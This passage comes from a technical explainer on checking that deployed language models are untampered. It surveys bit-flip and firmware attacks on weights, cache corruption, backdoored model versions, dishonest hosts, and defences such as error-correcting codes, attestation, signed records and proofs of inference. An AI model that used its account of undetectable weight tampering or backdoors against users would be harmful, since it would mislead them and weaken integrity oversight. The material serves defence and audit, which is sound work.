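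In the language model tests, each group of 12 weights had 48 protected bits and 88 check bits, and the method could correct up to 12 errors in a group. Attackers commonly flip a weight's sign bit, but this causes only one error per weight, or at most 12 in a group. The method can therefore undo any number of sign flips in the protected layers. A secret key determines which weights share a group, so it is hard for an attacker to concentrate more than 12 errors in one.

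Rahaman and colleagues tested SANAI against an attack that makes a model's answers wrong but keeps its text fluent. Flipping 160 bits cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 70.0% to 37.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. SANAI detected the attack and restored the score to 70.0%. The same kind of attack reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 78.5% to 76.0%, a drop the firm could easily overlook. In another test on a much smaller Qwen model, SANAI detected and fully corrected all 20 attacks, which each flipped between 1 and 100 bits, with no false alarms.

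The results for random errors are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, accuracy stays within about one percentage point of the original when up to 12% of bits are wrong, for both vision and language models. But in the paper's results, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score fell from 68.5% to 57.6% at an error rate of 6%, even with protection, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to runs that stored some check bits inside the protected layers, where errors could damage them too. Random errors on that scale are very unlikely in a working data centre, so the results for deliberate attacks matter more to the firm.

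SANAI has other limits:

- It can protect at most about 48% of the weights before it runs out of safe places for the check bits.
- Most of the tests assume that errors don't reach the layers that hold the check bits.
- An attacker who has the key can again concentrate errors in one group.

A hardware version of the checker would add 0.41% to the area of a small AI chip and wouldn't slow it down. It detects every flip of a single bit, but software has to repair the error. The researchers have only designed and simulated this checker, so the firm can't buy a GPU that has one.

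Hiding the check bits also changes some of the weights slightly, so the firm would have to add the bits before it hashes and signs the model.

### Checking data on its way into the chip

The chip running a language model rereads nearly all the weights from memory for each new token or batch of tokens. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the data during every read. The system treats everything outside the chip as open to attack, including the memory and its connections.

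SILK, the proposed system, handles 4-bit weights like this:

1. It divides the weights into units of 256 bytes and uses a secret key to compute a 36-bit check for each one. The check sits in the least important bits of the weights, and it also depends on the earlier units in the same stretch, so an attacker can't swap units around.
2. When the chip reads a unit, it recomputes the check and holds the unit back if it fails.
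3. In the fastest setting, the chip starts to compute with a unit once the next unit has also passed.
4. After 32 units, it compares a longer 128-bit check. No result leaves the chip until this check passes.

The second unit's check makes guessing impractical. The chip locks the key after 64 failures, so an attacker has about 65 chances to match a 36-bit number. The probability of success is roughly 65/2^36, or one in a billion. A successful guess would only get false data into the computation, and the 128-bit check would still have to pass before any answer came out.

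In simulations, SILK added 0.41% to the time needed to read all the weights of a small Qwen model, compared with 1.95% for a conventional design that stores its checks separately. SILK's worst-case slowdown for part of a computation was 2.4%. Perplexity rose by less than 0.4% on average for the 4-bit models tested. The overhead in circuit area is larger, as the guard and its memory take up an area equal to 25% of the accelerator's.

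None of the tampered data in the tests reached the output. However, successes against full-length checks would be too rare to count, so Qi and colleagues used checks of 4 to 8 bits to measure how often a persistent attacker gets through. The figure for full-length checks comes from a mathematical proof that assumes the underlying encryption method is ideal.

SILK also assumes that the chip and the software that adds the checks are trustworthy. It does not cover malicious models that somebody has authorised, so it would deliver version 7's weights to the chip exactly as the firm saved them.

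### Hashes on cached attention data

The server's memory also contains data that the model computes as it runs. A language model stores lists of numbers called keys and values for each token it reads, and uses them to process later tokens. Serving software often keeps the keys and values for a shared system prompt to avoid recomputing them for every customer. One flipped bit in this stored data can affect everyone whose request uses that prompt.

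Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated such flips in vLLM, a widely used serving program, with a Qwen model of 8 billion weights. In each of 2,400 trials, they flipped one bit in the shared data and compared the answers before and after. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changed 19.8% of answers, and flipping the highest exponent bit changed 91.9%. Only 176 trials produced obvious nonsense, mostly after flips in the highest exponent bit. The other changed answers looked normal. In one, the examples of atoms changed from "Hydrogen" or "Helium" to "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen".

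In a further test, the share of changed answers stayed about the same over 100 requests because the server kept reusing the damaged data. Requests that began with a different prompt were unaffected, so a test using only such requests would miss the fault.

The proposed defence hashes each block of shared data when the server first stores it, and again every time a request reuses it. If the hashes differ, the server discards and recomputes the block. In 120 trials, this caught every flipped bit, and it caused no false alarms in 3,000 ordinary requests.

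The server produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, so any slowdown was too small to measure. But the test handled one request at a time, on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, the check would have to copy 2.25 MiB from the GPU to the processor for each block of 16 tokens. A system prompt of 2,000 tokens would have 125 blocks, or about 295 MB. At 1 GB a second, hashing them would add about 0.3 seconds to every request. A faster hash, or one that runs on the GPU, would probably be necessary.

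The check also misses bits that flip after the server compares the hashes but before the GPU reads the data. Nobody has shown that a real attacker can flip bits in a chosen block of shared data, and vLLM's maintainers rejected the researchers' patch because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments. For a support service, this defence seems less urgent than protecting the weights, which affect every answer.

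| Defence | What it protects | Result in tests | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular hashing | Weights in memory | No test cited; should find any change still there at the next check | Reading all the weights each time | Nobody has altered the hashing program |
| SANAI | Up to about 48% of an 8-bit model's weights | Corrected 20 of 20 attacks on a small model | No extra memory; 0.41% more chip area for the hardware checker | The attacker doesn't have the key |
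| SILK | Weights and working data outside the chip | Blocked all tampered data in the tests | 0.41% more reading time; circuits equal to 25% of the accelerator's area | The chip is trustworthy |
| Cache hashing | Data shared between requests | Found 120 of 120 flips | Too small to measure for single requests | The data was correct when the server stored it |

The firm's model uses 16-bit weights on ordinary GPUs. Error-correcting memory and regular hashing are the two defences the firm could use straight away.

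### A damaged version with a valid hash

If a faulty GPU corrupts the weights during training, the firm hashes and signs the damaged weights. Check bits can't help either, because the firm would compute them from the same damaged weights.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on faulty machines that a cloud company had withdrawn from service, and compared the results with training on healthy ones. Most of the errors were small, but they could still lead to a model with different weights. Some caused sudden jumps in the training error. A firm training a model could spot these jumps in its logs but might never notice a gradual drift in the weights.

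Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, and attributes 6 of them to silent data corruption. That is about one detected case per 147,000 GPU-days. If the imaginary firm trains on eight GPUs for one day a month, it uses 96 GPU-days a year and would expect a detected case about once in 1,500 years. The real risk is higher, since this count leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Still, the base model took far more computing to train, so it is a more likely source of such damage than the firm's monthly updates.

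The firm can look for errors during training in several ways:

- **Compare copies.** In a common set-up, each GPU has its own copy of the weights, and all the copies should be identical after every update. Comparing their hashes reveals a GPU that applied an update wrongly. It misses a mistake made earlier in the calculation, because the GPUs average their results and all of them then apply the same wrong update.
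- **Repeat some steps.** The firm can rerun a few training steps on another machine of the same type with deterministic arithmetic. The results should match bit for bit, but repeating 5% of the steps adds about 5% to the cost and misses errors in the other 95%.
- **Check the save.** The firm can hash the weights in memory before writing the file, then hash the file and compare. This catches damage from the disk or network but not from training.

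Checkpoints saved during training are useful if the firm knows when the fault occurred. If the training error jumps at step 5,000, the firm can go back to a checkpoint from step 4,000 and continue on different hardware. Without a visible jump, it can't easily tell which checkpoints are sound.

### Tampering with the machine underneath

Checks that run on the server are reliable only if the server itself can be trusted. An intruder who controls its operating system can make the hashing program report the expected value regardless of what is in the GPU's memory. The firm could have the server hash the weights together with a new random number each time, so that an intruder couldn't reuse an earlier answer. But an intruder who kept a clean copy of the weights could still compute the right answer from it.

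In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a report on attacks of this kind. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, explains that a running model depends on layers of software and firmware (the built-in software that controls hardware), and that an intruder in any of them may be able to change the model. The easiest target is the host, the computer that runs the model. According to the report, a subtle change could make a coding model choose unsafe software components or weaken checks on security certificates.

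*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two attacks that Eclypsium demonstrated. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights to raise the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical help at once. The company says that such attacks take less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

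Eclypsium sells firmware protection products, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger. However, NVIDIA worked with it on the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), and 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block them. The firm should therefore check whether its own servers have these protections and whether they are turned on.

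An intruder may be able to change the weights without touching the firmware. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) tested a malicious Python module that rewrites weights in GPU memory to corrupt a model's answers. The module uses Rank-One Model Editing, a technique developed for changing individual facts in a language model. Security software that monitors only the main processor misses this tampering. Stojaczyk and Tinoco's company, Stealthium, sells a sensor that links each program running on the GPU to the Python code that launched it, and the sensor detected the tampering in their own test. Such a sensor could identify which module changed the weights, whereas a hash would only show that they had changed.

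### What hardware attestation adds

Hardware attestation lets a separate computer check a server before trusting it with a model. NVIDIA offers a service for this, which covers both the GPU and the main processor. It works roughly like this:

1. The chips hold private keys that the server's ordinary software can't read.
2. When the server starts, the hardware measures the firmware and software it is about to run, and signs the measurements.
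3. The attestation service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with reference values for unmodified versions.
4. If everything matches, the server receives the key it needs to decrypt the model.

An intruder who has changed the firmware can't forge a passing report without the chip's private key. The model stays encrypted until the server passes the test, so a server that fails never gets usable weights. In the design NVIDIA recommends, the server then loads the signed model directly into encrypted memory, isolated from the rest of the host.

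Attestation shows which software started, so it helps detect changes to the weights only if that software checks them. The firm should have the hardware measure both the program that verifies the model's signature and the certificate that program uses. Otherwise, an intruder could replace the program that loads the model without changing the firmware. Even with these measurements, firmware that matches the reference values can have an undiscovered flaw, and the firm still has to trust the chip makers.

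NVIDIA says that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. But a check at start-up can't detect a bit that flips or a program that misbehaves later. Restarting the servers one at a time each night would repeat the attestation, reload the weights from the verified file, and clear any errors that had built up in memory.

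## Showing which model produced an output

Even when a server holds the right weights, the customer sees only text. Someone may have altered the answer after the model wrote it, or a different model may have written it. A signature makes an altered answer easy to detect. Showing that the declared model wrote the text is much harder, because the party that signs is often the party under suspicion.

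### A signed record for every answer

Suppose a customer asks the firm's chatbot about returning a parcel, and version 12 answers, "You can get a refund within 30 days." Before the answer leaves, the server writes a short record containing:

- a hash of the full prompt, including the system prompt
- a hash of the answer
- the identifier of the model snapshot
- the sampling settings and the time
- the hash of the previous record

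The server hashes this record, signs the result and sends both with the answer.

This example of the check uses the toy RSA numbers from earlier (33 and 3 are public, 7 is secret). The prompt is represented by 6, the snapshot by 12, the settings by 1, the time by 4, and the answer by the number of days it promises. A record's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous record's hash by 3, adding these five numbers and dividing by 33. The previous hash is 5.

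1. The server computes 15 + 6 + 12 + 1 + 4 + 30 = 68, which leaves a remainder of 2.
2. It signs by raising 2 to the power 7, which is 128. The remainder is 29, and that is the signature.
3. A malicious router changes "30 days" to "180 days".
4. The customer's software computes 15 + 6 + 12 + 1 + 4 + 180 = 218, which leaves 20.
5. It raises the signature to the power 3, which is 24,389, and gets a remainder of 2. Since 20 isn't 2, it rejects the answer.

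The router could also strip the signature, so the software has to reject unsigned answers too. The software should fetch the firm's public key directly from the firm, not through the router.

The next record includes the 2 in its own hash, so deleting or editing the refund record later would break the chain, as in the firm's version history. Here too, the firm should regularly send the newest hash to its auditor.

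### If an intruder controls the signing server

An intruder on the signing server can get "180 days" signed as easily as "30 days", and every check will pass. Special hardware can stop the intruder from copying the signing key, but not from using it during the break-in.

When the firm discovers the break-in, it can revoke the key. Doing so casts doubt on every answer signed with it, including the genuine ones, but the auditor's copies show which records existed before the break-in.

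Customers can also misuse the key without breaking in. A customer could ask the chatbot to repeat the sentence "You can get a refund within 180 days" and receive a genuine signature on it. The hash of the prompt prevents the customer from passing the sentence off as the answer to a different question.

### A draft that covers the whole lifecycle

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such records. The format links five kinds of signed statement, covering the training data, the weights, any quantised copy, the deployment and each answer. An auditor could start from one answer and follow the hashes back to the training data.

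This is one person's proposal, not a standard. Sharif submitted it as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The first version, which lists its intended status as a standard, was dated 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October 2026. A firm can use the proposal's ideas but can't claim to comply with a standard by following it.

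The draft is sensible about keys. Those that sign answers last only days or weeks, which limits the damage if one leaks. A root key lasts for years, and Sharif acknowledges that whoever steals it can forge the entire chain. Other parts need work:

- The answers carry sequence numbers, which reveal gaps, but Sharif leaves the chained log to a separate draft.
- The customer's software is supposed to rebuild the signed record from the response, but the listed response headers omit two of the signed fields, the model version and the deployment identifier.
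- When the server streams an answer word by word, the signature arrives at the end, after the customer has read the text.

The statement about training data includes the number of documents that a poison screen flagged, which could have been 0 in month 7.

### Recomputing the answer

The signed record names a snapshot but doesn't prove that the server used it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A host can save money by running a smaller model, storing the weights with fewer bits or cutting off part of the prompt.

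If the firm has its own copy of the weights, it can check the output by running the model itself. This takes less computing time than generating the output did, because the checker already has the whole text and can process every position at once, while the original server had to produce the tokens one at a time.

The checker could require an exact match if both machines computed identically. *Vosti* (2026) describes a serving system that gives bit-for-bit identical results however the server batches its requests, as long as the model and deployment configuration stay fixed. An outside host usually has different GPUs and software, so the checker has to allow for rounding differences.

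*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this with a shared random seed. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, the checker can reproduce the random numbers, so only small differences in the scores remain.

Suppose the checker's totals are 9.00 for "30", 8.98 for "thirty" and 4.50 for "180". Rounding could explain why the host sent "thirty", whose total is only 0.02 below that of the checker's choice, "30", but it almost certainly couldn't explain the gap of 4.50 if the host sent "180". The method averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the gaps from honest machines.

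Karvonen and colleagues tested the method, Token-DiFR, on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The method could distinguish a model from its 4-bit version almost perfectly with 300 tokens of output. More subtle changes, such as storing the cached attention data with fewer bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the 30-billion-weight model, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest machines included different GPUs.

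So the test is more useful for checking a host's general conduct than for checking any one short answer. If the firm checks one answer in 100, it adds at most about 1% to the computing bill and would soon notice if the host were using a different model. But it would still have a 99% chance of skipping any particular altered answer.

The checker needs the weights, the whole prompt, the seed and the host's exact sampling procedure. At temperature zero it doesn't need the seed, but a dishonest host could behave properly on those requests and cheat on others.

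#### Fingerprints of the computation

TOPLOC, introduced by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), doesn't need a shared seed. For every 32 new tokens, the host records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the same text through the model and compares its own activations with the recorded ones. Large activations suit this because rounding disturbs them less than small ones.

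Ong and colleagues allow up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. Honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 such differences, while runs with a secretly altered system prompt produced at least 67. The method made no errors in the team's own tests, which included models with 8 to 70 billion weights.

But a fingerprint only shows that somebody ran the declared model over the text. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a host could write any text, then run the declared model over it and send a perfect fingerprint. The false "180 days" would pass this check. Token-DiFR is better here because it checks how the host chose each token.

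Ong and colleagues also warn that small fine-tuning updates are much harder to detect. The imaginary firm's monthly versions differ by this kind of update, so the firm might not notice if a host kept serving version 11 after the release of version 12. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) adds that TOPLOC works only if the provider cooperates.

### Committing to the computation and checking samples

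A customer without a GPU can't rerun a large model. The host can instead supply evidence that takes little work to check.

Most of these methods begin with a commitment, a short value that fixes a large set of numbers without revealing them. The host commits to the model's intermediate results before it knows which ones the checker will ask about. The checker then picks some, and the host reveals them with a proof that they match the commitment.

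Checking a calculation can take far less computation than repeating it. Suppose the host claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2) gives rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2.

1. Multiplying the second matrix by (1, 2) gives (2, 5), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (12, 26).
2. Multiplying the claimed result by (1, 2) also gives (12, 26), so it passes.
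3. If the host had written 9 instead of 8, the claimed result would give (12, 28), and the check would fail.

For two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the standard multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications, and the check takes about 50 million.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that commits to results from every layer and then checks selected layers. On LLaMA2-13B, the work after each answer added 0.97% to the host's time, and checking took 0.12% of the time of the original computation. The checker needs the published weights but no GPU. In the paper's tests, the method detected 96.0% of attacks, compared with 82.6% for TOPLOC. On three newer models with 9 to 14 billion weights, it detected between 94.9% and 96.3%.

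Baser and colleagues say that their method doesn't prove the whole computation correct. A host that can predict which layers will be checked can cheat in the others, so the checker should choose layers at least partly at random. The method also depends on a one-time setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge evidence.

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) give a full mathematical proof for each selected part of a model's run. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and proved 5 of them: the first, the last and 3 chosen at random. Generating the proofs took 1,259 seconds. Checking them took 46.3 seconds and did not require the model's weights. If only one of the 161 parts between the first and last is false, the chance of selecting it is 3/161, or 1.9%. It would take 37 independent audits of the same fault to reach a 50% chance of catching it, and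 160 to reach 95%.

The checker also has to supply a fresh random number after the host has committed to its results. Otherwise, the host may be able to work out which parts the checker will select and keep changing its false results until the selection misses them. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2.

Some schemes are faster but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an inference with Llama-2-7B. The newer scheme is faster because it replaces a cryptographic assumption with one based on how differently models' activations behave in experiments.

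### Proving the whole computation

A complete proof covers every step, so a false proof has almost no chance of passing. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, which suits companies that don't publish their models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) aims to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response.

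These systems have become much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a pass of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proving still took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. The proof is 135 MiB, and an ordinary processor core can check it in about 19 seconds. It covers every generated token, the random sampling and the point where the answer stops, so changing "30" to "180" would make the check fail.

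Sable's proofs apply to a modified version of the model, in which Solberg replaced the ordinary arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic to avoid rounding differences. The integer version's first-choice token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 percentage points on two standard tests. A host that uses Sable has to serve the integer version, and the firm would have to evaluate it as a separate model. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

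Anthropic's system, FlashProve, hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion of them, although each token uses only about 16 billion. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default and doesn't check random sampling. Solberg also says that if the host cuts an answer short, it still passes as a complete, shorter answer. Solberg has a rival system, but these claims are specific and a buyer can check them.

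Song's FlashProve-Next tries to avoid the integer version by proving samples of the ordinary computation, with an allowance for rounding. Its default settings guarantee detection only when at least half the cost-weighted computation or half the tokens break the rules. They don't guarantee detection of one altered number in a refund policy, which falls far below that threshold. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

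### Relying on a protected processor

The last approach runs the ordinary model inside a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. It extends hardware attestation from the server's software to its answers:

1. The protected software loads the model and checks its hash.
2. It creates a signing key that never leaves the protected area.
3. The chip signs a report that names the software, the model's hash and the new public key.
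4. The software signs each answer with that key, and the customer checks both signatures.

Hardware attestation also uses a signed record, but the chip maker certifies the software that controls the signing key. The host doesn't have to compute a proof or change the model's arithmetic, but the model must fit in the available protected hardware. The check has no statistical error rate because a signature either passes or fails. If somebody defeats the hardware's protection, every false answer passes.

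Song says the customer has to trust the chip maker's root keys and firmware, as well as the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. The approach also requires particular GPUs and, according to Song, doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines protected hardware with recomputation. The provider records the model's intermediate results, and the customer reruns selected blocks inside a protected processor. Matching hashes show that nobody altered the records, and results that agree within a tolerance show that the provider calculated correctly.

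| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | Errors | Models tested | Whom the user trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full prompt, seed | One pass through the model per answer checked | Almost none for 4-bit copies after 300 tokens; more for subtle changes | 8 to 30 billion weights | Whoever reruns the model |
| TOPLOC | Weights, full prompt, fingerprint | Also one pass | None in its own tests; missed 17% of attacks in Baser and colleagues' | 8 to 70 billion | Whoever reruns the model |
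| TensorCommitments | Weights, sampled results | 0.97% for the host, 0.12% for the checker | Missed about 4% of attacks on LLaMA2-13B | 9 to 14 billion | Whoever ran the setup |
| Sable | Commitment to the weights, 135 MiB proof | 41 to 50 times the computation | Negligible chance that a false proof passes | About 30 to 32 billion | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Protected processor | Chip's report, signed answer | Signing and encryption, but no proof | None unless the hardware fails | Depends on the hardware | The chip maker |

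### Why a valid proof can come with a false answer

All these methods compare an answer with what the declared model would have produced. If a backdoor makes version 7 give a customer the fraudster's telephone number, the signature is still valid, recomputation gives the same number, and a mathematical proof confirms every step that led to it, because the backdoor is part of the declared model. The checks also pass when an answer contains an outdated delivery charge or relies on a false document in the firm's knowledge store. Song explicitly leaves the truth of information from outside tools out of scope.

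Once somebody discovers the backdoor, the firm can still use the records to list the answers that came from versions 7 to 12, because each record includes the snapshot's version. To find the customers who received the false number, the firm also needs the text of those answers, because it can't search a hash for a telephone number.

### Choosing a method

For a low-stakes chatbot on the firm's own servers, signed and chained records are enough for everyday use. They add almost no overhead and let the firm detect a dishonest router. The firm could also rerun a small random sample of answers to catch its own mistakes, such as loading the wrong model version on a server.

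For a medical record that an auditor may question years later, the hospital should keep the full prompt, the answer, the seed, the settings and the exact snapshot of the model and its software, and have an independent service timestamp each signed record. The snapshot is essential because nobody can rerun the calculation without the old weights. A protected processor adds evidence of what ran at the time. The hospital should add a random number to each text before hashing it, since anyone could otherwise guess a short result such as "negative" and confirm the guess from its hash. A complete proof makes sense only if the hospital is willing to use the integer version of the model for the original diagnosis. Whichever method the hospital uses, a clinician still has to check that the answer is medically sound.

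A signature from an untrusted outside host is weak evidence of which model it ran. If the firm supplied the weights, Token-DiFR is the best starting point, provided the firm chooses the seeds and tests ordinary requests that the host can't distinguish from the rest. If the host keeps its weights secret, the firm can't rerun the model and has to choose between a protected processor and a zero-knowledge proof. The processor is the practical choice for most traffic, although the host's physical access to the machine makes hardware attacks a bigger concern. Proofs at 70 to 95 times the cost are worth considering only for a few high-stakes answers, and only if the settings cover the whole answer.

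## Detecting from its answers that a served model has changed

Many providers keep their weights secret and offer no signatures or proofs. Suppose the firm rents a model from one of them to translate customers' messages. The firm tested and approved the model in January. In March the same address still returns translations under the same model name, and the firm wants to know whether the January model is still producing them. It can only send prompts and study the responses.

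The provider may have changed something for ordinary reasons. It may have quantised the model to save money, moved it to new GPUs or edited a hidden system prompt, as xAI did with Grok. It may also have swapped in a cheaper model and kept the old name and price.

### Turning the question into a test

For any prompt, a model has some probability of giving each possible answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) calls these probabilities P for the reference model and Q for the model now being served. The firm can't see P or Q directly, so it has to use a sample of answers from each model to judge whether P = Q.

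Two samples from the same model will differ by chance, so the firm needs to know how large those differences can be. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model hasn't changed. The firm picks a threshold in advance, such as 1%, and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. The test's power is the share of real changes that it detects.

The firm can collect its reference sample from the same address at an earlier date to test whether the model has changed since then. It needs a sample from a trusted copy of the advertised model to test whether the provider is serving that model.

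### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some providers return logprobs along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and they can reveal a change that the text doesn't show. If the probability of "Hello" drops from 61% to 55%, "Hello" is still the most likely token, but its logprob falls from −0.50 to −0.60.

Logprobs also vary slightly between identical requests, because of the rounding differences that make a model's wording vary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with this by comparing averages:

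1. Send one short prompt, such as the letter "x", several times. Each time, ask for a single token of output and the logprobs of the top candidates.
2. Do the same again later.
3. Average each token's logprob over each set of responses. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing one can't be higher.
4. Find the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the sign, and average these differences over all the tokens.

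With n tokens, earlier averages a and later averages b, the result is:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here is an invented example with three tokens and four responses in each month.

| Token | January logprobs | Average | March logprobs | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| Hi | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.04, −1.06, −1.02, −1.04 | −1.04 | 0.16 |
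| It | −3.00, −3.01, −2.99, −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.04, −3.05, −3.03, −3.04 | −3.04 | 0.04 |

S is (0.10 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.10. To get a p-value, the firm runs a permutation test, which ignores the dates, divides the eight responses into two groups of four in every possible way, and computes S for each division. Only two of the 70 divisions, the real one and the same one with the groups swapped, give an S as high as 0.10. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%, which would raise an alarm at a 5% threshold but not at 1%. With five responses a month there are 252 divisions, so the p-value could be as low as 0.8%. For larger samples, software computes S for a random selection of divisions.

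### How small a change the method can detect

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions are made by fine-tuning the whole model or an adapter for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others have some weights deleted or random noise added. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, including Llama-3.1-8B.

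They evaluated each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing gets an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gets 1.

| Method | AUC | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues' method) | 0.670 | $146 |

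The lead over the algebra questions may be due to chance, because the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, but the difference in cost is very large. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and assume one response per prompt each hour, so ten responses take ten hours to collect. Collecting ten new responses every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

Logprob tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when only about one weight in 1,000 was missing, while model equality testing reached the same AUC only when half the weights were missing.

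Every method had trouble detecting adapters. In a small Qwen model, 16 steps of adapter training changed the weights about 1,400 times less than 16 steps of full fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the adapter's restricted form. But they also used the same very small step size for both, though adapter training normally uses a much larger one. An adapter trained in the usual way on 20,000 conversations would probably be easier to detect than those in the benchmark.

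### Changes on live services

Chauvin and colleagues also sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves one model). Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Each provider decides how to run its copy of such a model, so the served version can change even though the original remains available to download.

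Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked four providers about some earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 looks superficial, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of the tokenizer.

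The researchers probably missed many small changes. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The single training step that the method detected in the laboratory would be very unlikely to meet both conditions.

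The method's main limitation is that most providers don't return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a site that gives access to many providers' models, only 23% of the endpoints that answered returned them. A provider can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, so one-token requests no longer worked there.

### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

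*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the model's answers. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probabilities.

Suppose "Yes" and "No" have the same score, and a small change to the weights raises the score of "Yes" by 0.03. The software divides scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies the difference:

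- At temperature 1, the probability of "Yes" rises from 50% to 50.7%. The firm would need tens of thousands of answers to notice.
- At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to 95%, which a handful of answers can reveal.

On an ordinary prompt, one token is far more likely than the rest, so at low temperature the model outputs it both before and after a small change to the model. Chauvin and colleagues proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable when a single token is most likely, but nearly any change becomes easy to detect when two or more tokens are tied for most likely.

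Exact ties between tokens should almost never happen, but rounding varies with the other requests in the batch, so either of two nearly tied tokens can appear at temperature zero. This variation helps the tester find useful prompts.

The method, B3IT, works as follows:

1. Send many prompts of one token each, three times each, at temperature zero.
2. Keep any prompt that gives two different first tokens. An exact tie has a 75% chance of showing both in three attempts.
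3. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each token appears.
4. Later, send each of the five prompts three more times and compare the proportions.

If a prompt used to produce each of two tokens half the time and now produces only one of them, each token's share has changed by 0.5. When such a prompt is sent three times, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same token every time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in 1,000, so the method uses several.

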